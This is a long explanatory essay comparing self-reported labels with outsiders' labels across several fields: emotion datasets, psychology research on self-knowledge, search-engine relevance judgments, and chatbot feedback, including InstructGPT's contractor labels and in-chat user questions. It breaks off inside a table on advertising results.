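In one post, the writer reports a flat car tyre and says it may have been mischief. The writer rated both sadness and anger at 3. The readers saw sadness and surprise, but two rated anger at 0 and the third rated it at 1. A careful reader would suspect some anger in a person whose tyre a stranger may have damaged, but these readers had little time to consider this, as their pay assumed ten seconds per post. They also rated the emotions they received from a post, so a reader could honestly have reported their own surprise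 and left out the writer's anger.

The writers' ratings have weaknesses too. Some of the posts were nine years old, and the writers chose which ones to submit. But studies using other methods had similar results. *Differences in Emoji Sentiment Perception between Readers and Writers* (Berengueres and Castro, 2017) used comments from about 4,000 employees who also reported their happiness each day. Writers and readers agreed on 82% of emoji sentiment, but writers who used negative emoji reported feeling 26% worse than readers perceived. *CAREBench* (2026) contains emotion labels for 500 personal stories, both from the people who lived them and from five outsiders per story. The outsiders chose fewer emotions and rated negative ones as slightly less intense.

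These results suggest that a project looking for distress or hidden anger should collect writers' labels, at least for testing. Those labels may be less useful for training. When Kajiwara and colleagues trained BERT models on WRIME, the model trained on readers' labels predicted the writers' ratings better than the one trained on the writers' own labels (kappa 0.242, compared with 0.135). Jang and Frassinelli's sarcasm models also did better with readers' labels, though on an easier test.

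The overall figure does not show the models' failure on anger. Both WRIME models had an average error of 0.218 points on writers' anger, exactly the error of a program that answers "no anger" every time. The models had learned nothing measurable from either source of labels about anger, the emotion that readers missed most conspicuously. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) uses WRIME to look for expressions that conceal a writer's anger, so that software could point out where readers may misunderstand.

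### What the writer felt and what the post expressed

In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked writers separately about their feelings and their posts, which none of the studies above did. They collected 7,200 posts that combine text and an image from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. For each post, the writer described the event behind it, the emotions the event had caused and the emotions the post expressed. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers tried to reconstruct the writer's answers.

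In about 10% of posts, the main emotion the author felt differed from the main one they expressed. The share was 2% for posts that expressed joy and 15% for disgust. Li and colleagues' choice of question may therefore have changed relatively few labels. But 10% is probably too low for ordinary posts. Bagdon and colleagues asked people to recall an event that had caused a particular emotion, such as anger, and that they had then posted about. That request favours posts in which the emotion is visible, and a participant told to think of anger may have been inclined to report it as both the emotion they felt and the one they expressed.

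Readers had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the authors' labels for expressed emotion, compared with 0.57 against one another. Taking the majority vote of three readers raised the score against the authors' labels only to 0.48. A vote should have removed more of the errors if they were independent, so readers probably often made the same mistakes.

The readers' score for identifying the expressed emotion was 0.25 lower where that emotion differed from the one the author felt. One possible explanation is that authors did not hide their feelings as well as they thought, and readers noticed the felt emotion instead of the expressed one. Bagdon and colleagues mention that people tend to express more socially acceptable emotions than the ones they experience. In such cases, the author's label may record what the author hoped to express, and the reader's label may be closer to what the author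 felt.

Missing facts account for another part of the gap. The readers also described the event they thought had prompted each post. Their F1 score was 0.34 in the quarter of cases where their descriptions were least like the author's, and 0.61 in the quarter where they were most similar. This does not prove that knowing the event improved their answers, because an author who states plainly what happened may also state the emotion plainly.

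A second test comes closer to showing a cause. The researchers trained one model on the posts and another on the authors' descriptions of the events. The first had an F1 score of 0.50 and the second 0.60, which suggests that the authors had left useful information out of their posts, as the car owner did with the crash. The test may exaggerate how much they left out, even though the researchers removed the name of the target emotion from the descriptions. The authors had been asked for an event that caused that emotion, so they had reason to include whatever explained it.

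Knowing what happened to a writer is still not enough for readers to tell what the writer felt. The texts in crowd-enVENT, a collection presented by Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, are descriptions of events. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) reports that people wrote and labelled 6,600 descriptions of their own experiences, and that five readers each relabelled 1,200 of them. Bagdon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that readers are poor at reconstructing what the writer experienced.

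Part of the reason is that people judge the same event differently. Two car owners with the same family history might each have a brother who returns the car with a dented door. One is relieved that his brother is driving again, while the other is furious about the damage. Even a reader who knew everything about the crash couldn't tell which emotion the writer felt without knowing which owner wrote the post.

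## Self-reports compared with other people's reports and with behaviour

The emotion studies mostly assumed that writers know their own feelings. Psychologists have tested how well people know themselves by comparing their self-reports with other people's reports and with behaviour. People are good judges of some things about themselves, such as how anxious they are, and poor judges of others, such as how clever they are or why they made a choice.

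### Finding an outside standard

If a man calls himself calm and his friends call him irritable, a researcher needs a third source of information to find out who is right. Vazire and Mehl (2008) argue in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* that this source should be independent of both the self-ratings and the friends' ratings, and should reflect the person's everyday behaviour.

Earlier laboratory studies tended to find that other people's reports matched a person's behaviour more closely than the person's own reports did. In one that Vazire and Mehl review, acquaintances' ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the behaviour researchers observed, compared with 0.28 for self-ratings. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) But people may behave differently in a laboratory than in everyday life.

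Studies of daily life favoured self-reports over other people's reports. In one, people predicted events in their own lives, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat, more accurately than those close to them did. However, the researchers checked the predictions by asking the same people six months later what had happened. Someone who wrongly believes they are punctual may both predict and remember few missed appointments.

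Vazire and Mehl instead used a small audio recorder with 80 undergraduates, as Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013) describe in *This Examined Life*. The device recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes for four days, and the students could not tell when it was on. Each student produced about 300 usable recordings, and assistants listened to them for signs of activities such as laughing, typing and watching television.

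When checked against such recordings, reports from close friends and relatives were as accurate overall as the students' own. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire adds that students judged better how much they argued, while the people close to them judged better how much they attended class. The likely explanation for the surprising result about attendance is that the questionnaire asked how much students did each thing compared with other people. A student can remember every lecture they attended in the past week without knowing whether most students attended fewer.

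### What friends know better

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared 165 people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by four friends and up to four strangers. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the participants also took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion, which showed who took charge. Finally, they gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their own bodies to a stern experimenter in a cramped room. Assistants watched the videos for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand and mouth movements.

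| Kind of trait | Examples | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to observe | Anxiety, self-esteem | The person |
| Easy to observe | Talkativeness, assertiveness | Neither the person nor friends |
| Flattering to have | Intelligence, creativity | Friends |

On extraversion, the broader trait behind talkativeness and assertiveness, even strangers did as well as friends and the people themselves.

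Vazire explains the pattern with the self-other knowledge asymmetry model, which uses two properties of a trait. Observability is how easily other people can see the trait. Anxious people can hide their anxiety, so they know more about it than their friends do, but anyone in the room can hear who talks most. Evaluativeness is how desirable or undesirable the trait is. People find it hard to judge their own intelligence objectively because they have so much at stake, and find it less threatening to admit that a friend isn't brilliant.

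In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that friends and relatives often rated people higher than people rated themselves. Friends were more accurate only in that they gave the highest ratings to the people who scored highest. An example with three invented students shows how friends can give higher ratings and still be more accurate in this way.

| | Student A | Student B | Student C | Average error | Correlation with the test |
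|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test | 100 | 115 | 130 | | |
| Friends' guesses | 120 | 135 | 150 | 20 | 1 |
| Students' own guesses | 120 | 105 | 120 | 13 | 0 |

The friends' guesses are further from the true scores than the students' own, but they rank the students perfectly. A researcher should therefore use the friends' guesses to find out who is cleverest, but shouldn't rely on either group's guesses for each student's IQ.

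The result for anxiety is less secure than it looks, because people could have predicted their own nervousness by remembering earlier speeches, without any special insight into their feelings. The speech was an unusual, stressful task, and friends may never have seen the person in a similar situation. The model's predictions also fit the results better for hidden traits than for visible ones. In the essay, Vazire predicts that friends will judge overt behaviour better than the person does, but the study found no difference for talkativeness or assertiveness.

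A later study suggests that feedback matters as well as stakes. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) tested six abilities in 448 Austrian pupils aged about 14 or 18. Each pupil's abilities were also estimated by the pupil and two randomly chosen classmates. Pupils and classmates were both reasonably accurate about numerical ability, but among the 14-year-olds only classmates were accurate about verbal ability. Being good with numbers is about as flattering as being good with words, so the desire to look clever cannot explain the difference. Pupils may get clearer feedback from mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong. The two studies also had different results for creativity, which the pupils in this one judged fairly well.

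Neubauer and colleagues counted estimates as "reasonably accurate" at a correlation of 0.2, a lenient standard because such estimates account for only 4% of the variation in test scores (0.2 squared). They cite earlier research on how well people estimate their own abilities, in which the average correlation was 0.29, or about 8% of the variation.

### Why people chose the stockings on the right

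Knowing that you feel anxious is different from knowing what made you anxious. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements and behaviour.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality and explained why. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, so position must have affected many of the choices. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may habitually look at everything before choosing, which would favour the last pair they see.

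The result does not prove that the shoppers were unaware of the effect. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of several influences, so a shopper who mentioned the feel of the fabric could have been naming another real influence.

A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, tested where such explanations come from. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent academic results, had been in a serious car accident or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much these five factors had affected each rating. The researchers calculated the actual effects by comparing average ratings with and without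 each factor. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would affect their own judgement of someone.

| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

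The readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other three judgements, both groups were wrong in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the readers relied on common beliefs about what affects people, such as that good grades suggest intelligence, rather than observing their own reasoning, and were right when those beliefs happened to be right. They therefore propose that a correct report counts as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

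That is a sensible test, but the experiment applies it only to averages. Each woman read one version of the file, so nobody could know how she would have rated the applicant without the spilled coffee, or whether her report was right. Each correlation is also calculated from only five details, so a figure such as −0.31 is very imprecise.

### What Nisbett and Wilson leave standing

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their personal history, what they are paying attention to and their current sensations. They also accept that people know their own emotions, opinions and plans better than an observer does. The owner of the dented car can therefore be right about feeling relieved but wrong about why. The owner may think the relief came from the brother's return to driving when much of it came from getting the car back in time for work.

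Nisbett and Wilson are not entirely consistent about emotions and opinions, however. Elsewhere in the article, they describe an experiment in which people agreed to a second round of electric shocks. Those with a poor reason for agreeing showed a weaker skin response and learned a task better than those with a good reason, but did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson take this to mean that people judged the shocks differently but didn't report the difference. One could just as reasonably conclude that skin response is a poor measure of how much a shock hurts. Without an agreed standard for pain, we can't tell from the experiment which measure is wrong.

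Critics have disputed the claim about causes too. Some objected to the original statistical tests, reanalysed the data on the job applicant, and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and suggested studying the conditions under which people can report them.

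*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing, because introspection could reveal the process of deciding but the experiment asked about the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the pairs, thought the last one felt finer and chose it, without knowing that its position made it seem finer. She could hardly learn that by introspection. This is a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know why shoppers choose one pair over another.

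Other psychologists defend reports that people give by thinking aloud while they work on a task. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments do not rule out such reports, because the experimenters asked their questions seconds or minutes after people had chosen. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that interrupting people in the middle of a decision, or training them to observe their own thinking, might produce better reports.

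### How the question changes the answer

Even people who know the answer can respond differently when the question changes slightly. In a survey Schuman and Presser reported in 1981, interviewers asked people what they considered the most important thing for children to learn to prepare for life. When the interviewer read out a list that included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it. Without a list, only 4.6% gave an answer that fitted it.

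Neither figure can be taken as the true one, because a list reminds people of answers they agree with but would not have thought of, and also discourages answers that are not on it. The same thing may have happened to the dove's owner in the previous section, who ticked "optimism" on a list of 27 emotions.

The numbers on a rating scale also affect people's answers. More people rate themselves as highly successful in life on a scale from −5 to 5 than on one from 0 to 10, although both have eleven points. This is probably because people read the bottom of the first scale as failure and the bottom of the second as only a lack of success, so they place an ordinary life higher on the first.

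The order of questions can also affect the answers. Someone who has just answered a question about their marriage may give it more weight when next asked how satisfied they are with life as a whole. The usual size of such effects is disputed. A review on the blog Replication Index argues that an influential 1999 chapter by the psychologists Schwarz and Strack cited the evidence selectively, and that the evidence for their claims about reports of well-being is weak. Order effects are therefore a reason to test a questionnaire with its questions in different orders, but not to dismiss reports of life satisfaction altogether.

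### How memory changes the answer

People who have to remember an earlier state often reconstruct it from what they think now. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on busing, the policy of transporting pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, some of the students discussed it in groups of three who shared the same view. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued against each group.

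Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along. No participant reported that the discussions had changed anyone's mind.

Students who had not been through the persuasion recalled their original views accurately, so the persuasion, rather than the delay of a week or two, caused most of the errors in recall. Similarly, someone who labels an old post may have since made up with the friend they were angry at, and so wrongly remember being calm when they wrote it.

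Reports about reasoning are less reliable. In one comparison of methods, people who described their thoughts after finishing a task forgot or made up a substantial part of them, whatever the task. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, as people forget what influenced them and give the usual explanation for such behaviour instead.

### When a self-report is strongest

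A self-report is most trustworthy when the person describes a current state, gains little from any particular answer, understands the question and answers soon. Each condition guards against a different error, so meeting three does not make up for missing the fourth. *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (2019) compared people's reports of their behaviour at particular moments with an outside measure. The reports were fairly accurate about how outgoing and conscientious people were being, but the evidence was weaker for agreeableness, perhaps because few people like to admit that they are being unpleasant.

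The best question for the car owner would be "How do you feel about your brother driving again?", asked in private just after the owner wrote the post. A much worse one would be "Why did you agree to lend him the car again?", asked a month later with the brother in the room. The owner would then have to explain a cause instead of describing a feeling, would be relying on memory and would have a reason to be tactful. A friend who knows the family might answer the second question as well as the owner.

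## Search results judged by the people who typed the query

Suppose the owner of the dented car searches the web for "driving again after crash", hoping to find lessons that would rebuild the brother's confidence. A stranger who sees only the query might give the highest rating to a page about insurance premiums, which the owner would ignore. The conditions are good for a self-report because someone who types a query, like someone who asks a chatbot a question, knows what they want and can judge the results on the spot.

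Researchers test search engines with relevance judgments. Each judgment is a grade for how useful one document is for one query, such as 0 for irrelevant, 1 for relevant and 2 for highly relevant. Researchers run the engine on a fixed set of queries, look up the grades of the documents it returns and average the results. The simplest score is the share of the top ten documents that are relevant. Other scores are higher when the best documents come first. A test can need thousands of grades, so researchers usually pay strangers to supply them.

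### Gold, silver and bronze judges

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, divide judges into three classes. Gold judges are experts in the search task who created the topic, a statement of what someone is looking for. Silver judges are experts who did not create the topic, and bronze judges are neither experts nor creators. Gold judges therefore supply author labels, while the others supply reader labels.

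The three groups often disagreed about individual documents. Bailey and colleagues then ranked the same search systems by each group's grades. In *Assessors Agreement*, Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016) report how similar the rankings were using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Judges compared | Tau, on two scoring measures | Pairs of systems in the same order |
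|---|---|---|
| Gold and silver | 0.96 and 0.94 | 98% and 97% |
| Gold and bronze | 0.73 and 0.66 | 87% and 83% |

Replacing the topic's creator with another expert made almost no difference to the rankings, but replacing the creator with a non-expert (a "bronze" judge) did. In this test, expertise seems to have mattered more than having created the topic. Bailey and colleagues conclude that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute for the topic's creator.

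How carefully judges work also matters. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) wrote 50 topics they wanted to know about and graded 10,333 documents themselves (the gold assessments). Five students in Japan and five professional labellers in China graded the same documents (the bronze assessments). Average kappa between gold and bronze judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.53, depending on the group and the order of the documents. Kappa between the two bronze groups was 0.46, so strangers agreed with a topic's creator about as well as with each other.

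The professionals spent about 41 seconds on each document and the students about 21. Rankings based on the professionals' grades were closer to the gold judges' rankings, with a tau of 0.52 to 0.80, compared with 0.25 to 0.49 for the students.

Gold judges also made mistakes. Sakai and colleagues rechecked 218 documents that they had graded irrelevant but both bronze judges had graded relevant, with at least one bronze judge choosing highly relevant. They changed their minds about almost half. These were the grades most likely to be wrong, so the proportion does not apply to their other grades, and knowing that two people had accepted a document may have swayed them. Still, people who know exactly what they are looking for can miss it on a long page.

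### Owners and strangers choose between two lists

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) tested whether the person who typed a query judges its results better than a stranger does. Agreement between judges cannot show this, so they built pairs of result lists in which one list was better on average, relying on the principle that Google's ranking is usually better than a rearrangement of it.

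Over 19 weeks, researchers asked a large pool of paid assessors in the United States for queries from their own Google histories and collected 23,530. Assessors then saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side and picked the list they would prefer if they had typed the query. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors chosen at random. The screen did not show whose query it was.

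Choosing the better list scored 1, no preference scored 0 and choosing the worse list scored −1. The table gives the smallest number of assessors needed to show a statistically significant preference for the better list.

| Experiment | Better list | Worse list | Owners needed | Others needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant results | Google's result 1, then 12 to 20 | Result 1, then 42 to 50 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
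| Swaps | Google's top ten | Two of results 2 to 5 swapped with two of 6 to 10 | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| Two insertions | Google's top ten | Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| One insertion | Result 1, then 12 to 20 | The same, with result 21 in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| Missing word | Google's top ten | Top ten for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

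Owners had the higher average score in all five experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only for distant results, swaps and the missing word. It was never more than 0.049 on a scale from −1 to 1. A small difference can still save many assessors, because the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 × s / m)²

where m is the average score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If strangers average 0.10 and owners 0.13, with the same s, a test needs only (0.10 / 0.13)² = 0.59 times as many owners, a saving of 41%.

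Owners had a different advantage over strangers in each experiment. They were less likely than strangers to have no preference when the comparison involved distant results. When a word was missing from the query, they were less likely to choose the worse list. One query in that experiment, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", became "Chase Freedom double warranty", and the person who typed it presumably knew whether "Mastercard" mattered.

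### Testing the design

Google's own ranking determined which choices counted as correct, and Mease worked at Google. An owner with a good reason to prefer the "worse" list lost a point. This is a minor problem when the worse list comes from much further down the ranking, since few people would expect results 42 to 50 to be as good as results 12 to 20. It is more serious for owners with unusual needs. If most people who search for "driving again after crash" want insurance advice, Google may rank insurance pages first, and an owner who wanted something else would lose points for correctly preferring other pages. The experiments may therefore understate how much owners know.

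Memory could have the opposite effect. Every owner had already searched Google for the query, and in three of the experiments the better list was Google's top ten, so owners could have picked it because it looked familiar. Chouldechova and Mease designed the distant-results experiment to prevent this. Both lists started with Google's first result and contained nothing else from its top ten, so neither looked more like the page the owner had seen.

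The 21% saving in that experiment is therefore the safest estimate of how much an owner's knowledge helps, although the saving from the missing word was about twice as large. Memory probably does not explain the whole difference, because owners could also have recognised Google's top ten in the two-insertions experiment, where they had almost no advantage.

A sixth experiment used 4,420 of the queries to test a change Google was considering, rather than treating Google's existing ranking as the standard. Paid assessors had disliked the change in earlier tests, but users' behavior in live traffic was much closer to neutral. In this experiment, strangers also disliked the change, while owners were close to neutral.

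This result is the most relevant to a search company but also the least certain. Chouldechova and Mease published neither the details of the change nor the traffic data, and they admit that their argument cannot be convincing without them. One match between two nearly neutral results could also be a coincidence.

A company also cannot easily find and recruit the people who typed the queries in its logs, and the queries that people volunteer are not typical. The volunteered queries in this study had about half as many spelling errors as a random sample of Google queries.

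### Why a different judge rarely changes the winner

The conclusion of *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) seems to imply that search results need not be judged by the person who wrote the query. Voorhees worked at NIST, the US standards institute. NIST runs TREC, a series of workshops where teams test search systems on shared topics. For one workshop, each topic's author graded the documents, and two other assessors then regraded a sample of them.

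*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports substantial disagreement between the author and two other assessors. Of the documents accepted by the author or the other assessor, the share accepted by both was 0.42 for one assessor and 0.49 for the other. These figures are too high because the sample contained most of the documents the author had accepted but few of those the author had rejected. The corrected estimates are 0.30 and 0.35.

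Yet the systems' rankings hardly changed. According to NIST, the average tau between rankings based on different judges was 0.938. With 33 systems there are 528 pairs, so changing judges reversed the order of only about 16 pairs on average.

An invented example shows how this fits with Chouldechova and Mease's results. Two search engines, A and B, each return one page for each of 100 queries. The people who typed the queries grade all 200 pages, and then two groups of strangers each do the same. One group is careless and gets a random 30% of its grades wrong. The other group's only mistake is to grade half of B's irrelevant pages as relevant, because B favours pages that repeat the words of the query.

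| Judges | A's relevant pages | B's relevant pages | Grades that differ from the owners' | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 60 | 40 | 0 | A, by 20 |
| Careless strangers | 54 | 46 | 60 | A, by 8 |
| Strangers misled by wording | 60 | 70 | 30 | B, by 10 |

The careless strangers correctly mark 70% of A's 60 relevant pages as relevant and wrongly mark 30% of its 40 irrelevant ones the same way, so they count 42 + 12 = 54 relevant pages for A. The same calculation gives B 28 + 18 = 46. Their errors affect both engines, so A still wins, as Voorhees would expect. But A's lead shrinks from 20 to 8, and detecting the smaller lead takes about six times as many queries. Owners are therefore more efficient judges, as Chouldechova and Mease found, even when strangers would eventually pick the same winner.

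The strangers misled by wording change half as many grades, but they reverse the result because their errors favour one system. A count of disagreements does not measure this bias, and adding more queries would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Real judges make both kinds of error. Palotti and colleagues cite early work by Lesk and Salton, who argued that rankings stay stable because a test includes many queries and because judges disagree mainly about borderline documents. But in their own study of medical searches, they found that stability depended on which judges were swapped. Tau stayed at 0.90 or above when they exchanged one paid medical student's grades for another's, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.81 when they used grades from unpaid students, who worked under time pressure and without training.

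The unpaid students tended to grade pages by how well the pages matched the query, ignoring whether they would help with the medical condition described. This error favours systems that match words. On one scoring measure, the students' grades produced a tau of 0.64, barely better than the 0.60 from random grades.

Strangers may also have done well in Voorhees's study because TREC topics include a description of what the person wants. Chouldechova and Mease's strangers saw only the query. If the car owner had added "I want lessons for a nervous driver", most strangers would have rejected the insurance page.

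### A few searchers' labels and a model that produces the rest

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how Microsoft's search engine Bing uses searchers' own labels to choose a language model and prompt for grading results in bulk. Employees, contractors and members of the public mark results as good, neutral or bad at about the time they search, and the records include a description of what they wanted. The team then tries different models and prompts, and keeps the combination whose grades most often match the searchers' preferences.

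The searchers provided far fewer labels than the model, but their collection was still large, with about 2.5 million pairs of results in about ten languages at the time of the study. The table compares how well different labellers matched the searchers' labels.

| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowdworkers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowdworkers | | 1 |
| Best crowdworkers | 19% higher | 5 |
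| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | 1/20 |

The Microsoft team published only relative accuracy, which makes the result hard to interpret. A 28% relative gain could mean a rise from 60% to 77% or from 75% to 96%. Thomas and colleagues also report that retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels produced roughly six months' worth of improvement in one step.

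A test on public data shows that the searchers' labels were necessary for choosing a prompt. The team had GPT-4 grade 3,000 documents that the creators of TREC topics had already graded. Across 32 prompts, its agreement with the creators (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking the model to rate a page's topic and trustworthiness before its overall relevance improved agreement most, while asking it to imitate five judges reduced it. The team then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 with no obvious reason for the differences.

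Fairly few labels were enough to choose a prompt. The team repeatedly split the 3,000 documents in half, picked the best of the 32 prompts on one half and tested it on the other half. The chosen prompt beat the basic prompt in all 1,000 trials.

The method is less proven on ordinary queries, which come without descriptions, and Thomas and colleagues expect the model to be less accurate on them. Adding a detailed explanation to the public topics raised kappa by only 0.06 on average, but a model may need little help to interpret a topic such as the achievements of the Hubble telescope, whereas it has no background information about the car owner's brother.

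Search engines could also end up optimized for the model that grades them instead of for the people who search. Thomas and colleagues saw no sign of this at Bing, where trained assessors regrade a sample of the model's labels every week. When there is a large disagreement, the team sides with the model about as often as with the assessors.

Human judges' labels carry a similar risk. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeats Voorhees's test on a TREC collection from 2019, with two new judges for every topic. Agreement between judges was again low, but the rankings of the search systems were again stable. The researchers then scored the human judges as if they were search systems, and could no longer distinguish their scores from those of the best systems. Because people disagree about what is relevant, the researchers put the realistic maximum at about 0.81 on a measure from 0 to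 1. The collection's official judges had not typed the queries, so a system that scores higher than that may have learned those judges' preferences without getting better at giving searchers what they want.

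## Chatbot answers judged by the people who asked

OpenAI relied on strangers, rather than the people who had typed the requests, to judge the answers when it trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Suppose the owner of the dented car types, "Write a message to my brother about the car." A stranger comparing two drafts might choose the firm one about the petrol and the dent. The owner, who is glad the brother is driving again, would want the friendlier one.

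### Hired labellers in place of users

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers to some requests and, for others, ranked four to nine model answers per request. Most of the requests came from customers who typed them into a test page for OpenAI's earlier models. The contractors had to work out what the person making each request wanted and skip any request that was too unclear. The researchers then trained a reward model on the rankings, as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries.

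The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the original group. But the new contractors had not written the requests either. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors may have misjudged what users wanted. Contractors supplied all the preference ratings, so the size of any error is unknown.

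The paper openly describes whose preferences the model learned. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. The researchers also influenced the labels by writing the instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers determined which requests the labellers saw, and those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. A customer's wishes can also conflict with those of its product's users, for example if the customer wants them to spend more time on its site.

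At first, labellers also had to mark answers as potentially harmful. The team dropped the question because labellers could not know where an answer would end up and had to speculate too much about how someone would use it. Harvey and colleagues call this problem impossibility, and a more careful labeller would have faced it too.

### Questions shown to users as they type

Ma and colleagues collected their 185,548 answers by asking users directly in a chatbot. A small language model checks each message for anything the company wants to know, such as the user's mood or how soon they might buy something. If it finds enough, a model writes four short questions, which appear in a pop-up. Users must wait five seconds before answering and earn $0.08 per answer. They answered 84% of the questions they saw.

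The team compared users with outsiders on 1,962 questions about feelings, which 327 users had answered. Each question had four options, so random guessing would match the user's answer 25% of the time. Three crowdworkers and three language models predicted the user's answer to every question, and three experts did so for 300 of them.

| Who answered | Matched the user | Matched the user when all three agreed | Kappa within the group |
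|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 42% to 43% | 63.0% (46 questions) | 0.12 |
| Language models | 42% to 43% | 50.5% (746 questions) | 0.36 |
| Crowdworkers | 33.2% | 37.4% (262 questions) | 0.07 |

The exact figures for the first two groups are 42.76% and 42.33%, but the paper's text and table assign them to opposite groups. The "experts" were 30 volunteers recruited through the team's personal contacts and briefed individually. The crowdworkers spent about 18 seconds per question, which the team estimated was too little time to read the conversations properly, so their score mainly reflects haste.

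The models agreed with one another far more than the experts did, but when all three models agreed, they were right less often than three experts who agreed. Models probably share assumptions about how people feel, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. The comparison is imprecise because the experts were unanimous on only 46 questions.

Some of the low scores are due to the answer options. One user asked about indoor pools heated to 96 degrees in Panama City, and the options for what was driving this need were "Looking to relax", "Need stress relief", "Just curious" and "Seeking comfort". Three of these could be true at once, so an outsider who understood the user perfectly might still pick a different one than the user did. The true reason, perhaps a bad back, might not be on the list, because a model had guessed the options from the conversation. The match rate of 42% is good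 evidence that outsiders cannot reproduce users' clicks, but it probably understates how well outsiders understand users.

### Whether earlier answers predict later ones

Users' answers would make poor gold labels if people clicked at random. Ma and colleagues tested whether they did by having a language model predict a user's answer to one question after seeing five other questions the same user had answered. In some runs the five questions came with the user's own answers, and in others with answers from experts, models or crowdworkers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

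| Predicting model | User's own answers | Experts' | Models' | Crowdworkers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 46.2 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.9 | 43.6 | 42.7 | 40.8 |

The user's own answers helped most with every model, beating the best outside source by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The team concludes that users' labels are the most consistent and predictive of the four kinds.

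Each user's answers are at least consistent with one another. But the task was always to predict the user's own answer, which gave users' labels an advantage unrelated to their accuracy. If someone always clicked the mildest option, whatever they felt, their earlier answers would help predict the next one, while an expert's accurate account of their feelings would not. Some users may well have had such habits, since the sample included only people who had completed at least ten of these paid tasks, and the company had already banned some users for sending messages just to trigger more questions.

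A fairer test would use each set of labels to predict something that neither users nor outsiders had labelled, such as what the user did next.

### The advertising result

The team's advertising experiment comes closer to such a test because it measured clicks. The company trained its product recommender on users' answers and showed the resulting advertisements in the chatbot for about four weeks. On eight of those days, it also showed advertisements from an established advertising firm.

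| | Advertisements shown | Clicks | Stated click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
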